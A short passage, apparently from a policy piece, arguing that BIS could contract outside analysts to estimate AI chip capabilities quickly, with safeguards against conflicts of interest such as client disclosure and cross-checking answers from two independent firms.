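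Contracted analysts can produce an estimate within weeks, before a laboratory could set up a test. Before the 2023 limits took effect, SemiAnalysis showed what an H20 could do. Some firms also sell research to the companies that the rule would affect, or to investors, who could profit from knowing what BIS had asked. A contract could require a firm to disclose those clients, keep the questions secret and hand over its calculations. BIS could also give the same question to two firms that don't share data, and have its own engineers find out why the answers differ.
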